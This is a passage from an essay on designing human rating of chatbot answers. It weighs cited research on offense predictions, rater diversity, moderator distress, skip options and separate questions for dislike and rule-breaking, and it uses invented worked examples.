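People predicted others' offense moderately well on general comments. On guns they did about as well as chance, and on abortion only two of the six predictions were clearly better than that. These predictions were of little use for picking out the comments that offended the other group. Most individual predictions may still have been right, because kappa can be close to zero when nearly all the comments get the same label.

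Raters can also agree on predictions that are wrong, so a company that checks only for agreement can miss the error. Republicans and Independents agreed fairly well with each other about which abortion comments would offend Democrats, with a kappa of 0.57, but neither group's predictions matched the Democrats' own answers.

In DIVE, differences between groups also shrank when raters judged harm to others instead of harm to themselves. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater fell from 0.57 to 0.53, and the probability for a woman over a man fell from 0.55 to 0.52. A company that pays for a varied pool of raters but asks them only about other people's reactions loses some of that variety.

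### What happens to the rater's distress?

Another objection to a set-aside clause is that the rater still reacts, even if the company doesn't count her reaction. Much of the research on this concerns content moderators, who decide which posts, pictures and videos a platform should remove.

In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators. They looked for participants through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material. On a standard questionnaire, 25.9% scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 48.5% above the cutoff for probable depression. On average, the moderators reported about 13 unwanted memories of their work in the previous two weeks.

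People can score above the cutoff on a PTSD questionnaire without being diagnosed with the disorder. In a smaller American sample, 5 of 19 moderators exceeded the cutoff, but trained interviewers diagnosed only one of them with PTSD. Among 26 data labelers and technology support workers, about 15% exceeded the cutoff and the interviewers diagnosed nobody. The interviewers did find that PTSD symptoms were much more severe on average among the moderators than in this second group. Middlesex University's *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025) reports a similar share, just over a quarter of 160 moderators surveyed, but for moderate to severe psychological distress rather than PTSD.

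Many chatbot raters have jobs closer to those of the data labelers, who didn't expect to see distressing material, than to those of the moderators. Other raters deliberately look for such material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes red-teamers, who repeatedly try to make AI models produce harmful content and document what they find. Anthropic's crowdworkers similarly tried to get a chatbot to say offensive and harmful things.

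Gauthier and colleagues found that hours spent on distressing content did not significantly predict how severe the international moderators' PTSD symptoms were, once they accounted for other features of the work. Moderators who had discussed their job with fewer people had worse symptoms, as did those who relied on avoidant coping, such as drinking or giving up on dealing with a problem. The survey can't show which came first, since people with severe symptoms may withdraw from others. The findings are still a reason to word a set-aside clause so that raters don't take it as an instruction to keep quiet about how the work affects them.

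A mental technique doesn't necessarily protect people either. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence of protection*, had 202 people decide whether 32 images, many of them graphic, broke a platform's rules. The researchers told about half of the participants to imagine thick bulletproof glass between themselves and each picture, a technique that some guides recommend to journalists. Afterwards, all participants read an unrelated article for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to them. Those who had imagined the glass reported an average of 9.4 unwanted memories, compared with 9.9 in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The technique also didn't reduce anxiety or negative mood.

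That result is about one technique. McDonough and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 studies in which creating psychological distance moderately reduced emotional reactions. Judging a story without relying on disgust is also different from feeling less disgusted, and a rater might manage one without the other.

A rater who marks down a crime story because it disgusted her has still read it, so counting her offense wouldn't spare her the distress. The research on raters' distress is therefore a stronger argument for limiting exposure, supporting raters and letting them refuse material than for letting disgust decide the label.

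### How skipping changes the labels

Rastogi and colleagues let their raters skip images. Raters saw the prompt first, and the image stayed hidden unless they chose to view it. Each image's labels therefore come only from raters who were willing to look at it.

In the earlier invented example of the crime story, 40% of raters always pick the sanitized draft out of distaste, and the faithful draft wins 48% of the comparisons. If half of those raters skip the story instead, the other half make up 20 of every 80 remaining raters, or 25%, and the faithful draft wins 0.75 × 80% = 60%. The skip button has nearly the same effect as the clause that halved the group, which produced 64%.

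Here the change helps the company, because the raters who left were marking down a harmless story. If the answer were a racist joke, the people it targets might be the most likely to skip it, and the company would lose the raters best able to explain what is wrong with it. Letting people leave the project altogether can have a wider effect, because someone who quits after a gory story also stops rating roasts and political arguments, and the whole pool gradually becomes more tolerant.

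A company can let raters skip answers and still learn from the skips. It could record each skip, offer an optional list of reasons and compare skip rates between groups. If most Black raters skipped an answer that most White raters labeled, the company should treat the missing labels as a warning and review the answer, without making the raters who skipped it look at it again.

### One answer, two questions

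Separate questions let a company record a rater's offense without using it as the label. Suppose a user asks for a funny farewell toast for a colleague who is moving to Lagos, Nigeria. The chatbot's toast includes a joke that she should hide her wallet before greeting her new neighbors. The guideline says that an answer breaks the rule if it contains a slur or a threat. Raters answer two questions:

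1. Do you personally dislike anything in this answer? If so, which words?
2. Does this answer break the rule? If so, which words break it?

The table shows invented results for 12 raters, three of whom have Nigerian family, with the bloody crime story for comparison.

| | Farewell toast | Crime story |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who say it breaks the rule | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Raters who dislike it | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
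| Raters with Nigerian family who dislike it | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Words they point to | The joke about the wallet | Various bloody scenes and swear words |
| Label for training | Allowed | Allowed |
| Next step | Ask the rule's authors to review the joke | None |

If the company had asked only one of the questions, it would have recorded the same result for both answers, which on the first question was four objections to each. Asking both shows that the objections to the toast come from the people it jokes about and concern the same sentence.

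If four raters had objected at random, they would have included all three raters with Nigerian family in only 9 of 495 cases, or about 1.8% of the time. That seems convincing for one toast, but a company with 10,000 similar answers would see about 180 such patterns by chance. So the pattern should prompt a person to read the toast, but shouldn't change the label automatically. If the people who wrote the rule decide it should cover demeaning stereotypes, they can rewrite it and search the stored objections for other answers to relabel.

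Weerasooriya and colleagues' survey suggests that people can find a comment offensive and still think it should be allowed. Raters were asked about both offense and whether each comment should be allowed on social media. Of the general comments they found offensive, Democrats and Republicans each wanted to disallow only 23%, and Independents 17%. The raters gave their own opinions rather than applying a written rule, so the survey doesn't show how accurately they would have applied one.

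A company should also test both orders of the questions before relying on either, since Kern and colleagues found that question order can shift labels. Asking about dislike first might let a rater express her disgust and then move on, or it might keep the disgust in her mind while she considers the rule.

### Scales, escalation and a wider pool

A company can also divide the question about content into smaller ones. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, had eight annotators grade 1,500 AI-generated images for five kinds of harm, each on a scale from none to extreme. Annotators based each grade on both how graphic the image was and whether it seemed intended to depict or promote the harmful content.

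A combined grade can hide whether a story promotes violence or only depicts it, which is the distinction that matters most for fiction. It might give "moderate" to both the debt collector's story, which is graphic but does little to promote violence, and a gentle essay that recommends self-harm. With separate scales for graphicness and promotion of harm, a rater could record that the story is extremely bloody without implying that anything is wrong with it, and the company could decide how each score should affect the label.

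The annotators agreed closely on violence and sexual content, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85 for each, but less on stereotypes (0.62) and hate speech (0.61). All eight had a Greek cultural background. A more varied group might agree less, especially on hate speech and stereotypes, which depend more on cultural context.

Escalation is useful when only one person sees the problem. If the pool had included one rater with Nigerian family, her objection to the toast would have been one vote among 12, but she could still have escalated it to someone with the authority to change the rule. OpenAI's contractors already escalate tasks with potential safety concerns. In a similar process for offensive content, raters should explain who would be hurt and how, so that reviewers don't have to read every complaint about swearing. Raters paid by the task should also be paid for the time they spend writing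 the report.

A varied pool makes it more likely that somebody will notice the problem, but it is expensive. The raters in DIVE received $22.50 each, so their pay alone came to more than $14,000 for 1,000 images. Few companies would spend over $14 on every label, but they could afford to have a varied pool check a sample of the answers their regular raters had labeled.

Recruiting by race, age and gender doesn't guarantee a variety of views. In DIVE, Black raters aged 44 and over agreed with each other only slightly more than with everyone else, unlike the youngest Black raters. In Sap and colleagues' study, beliefs about racism predicted the ratings much better than race did. A company that wants to know whether its rule overlooks something should therefore ask raters a few questions about their attitudes as well as their background. It would also need their consent to store the answers,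 because a leaked record linking a rater's politics to her work could harm her.
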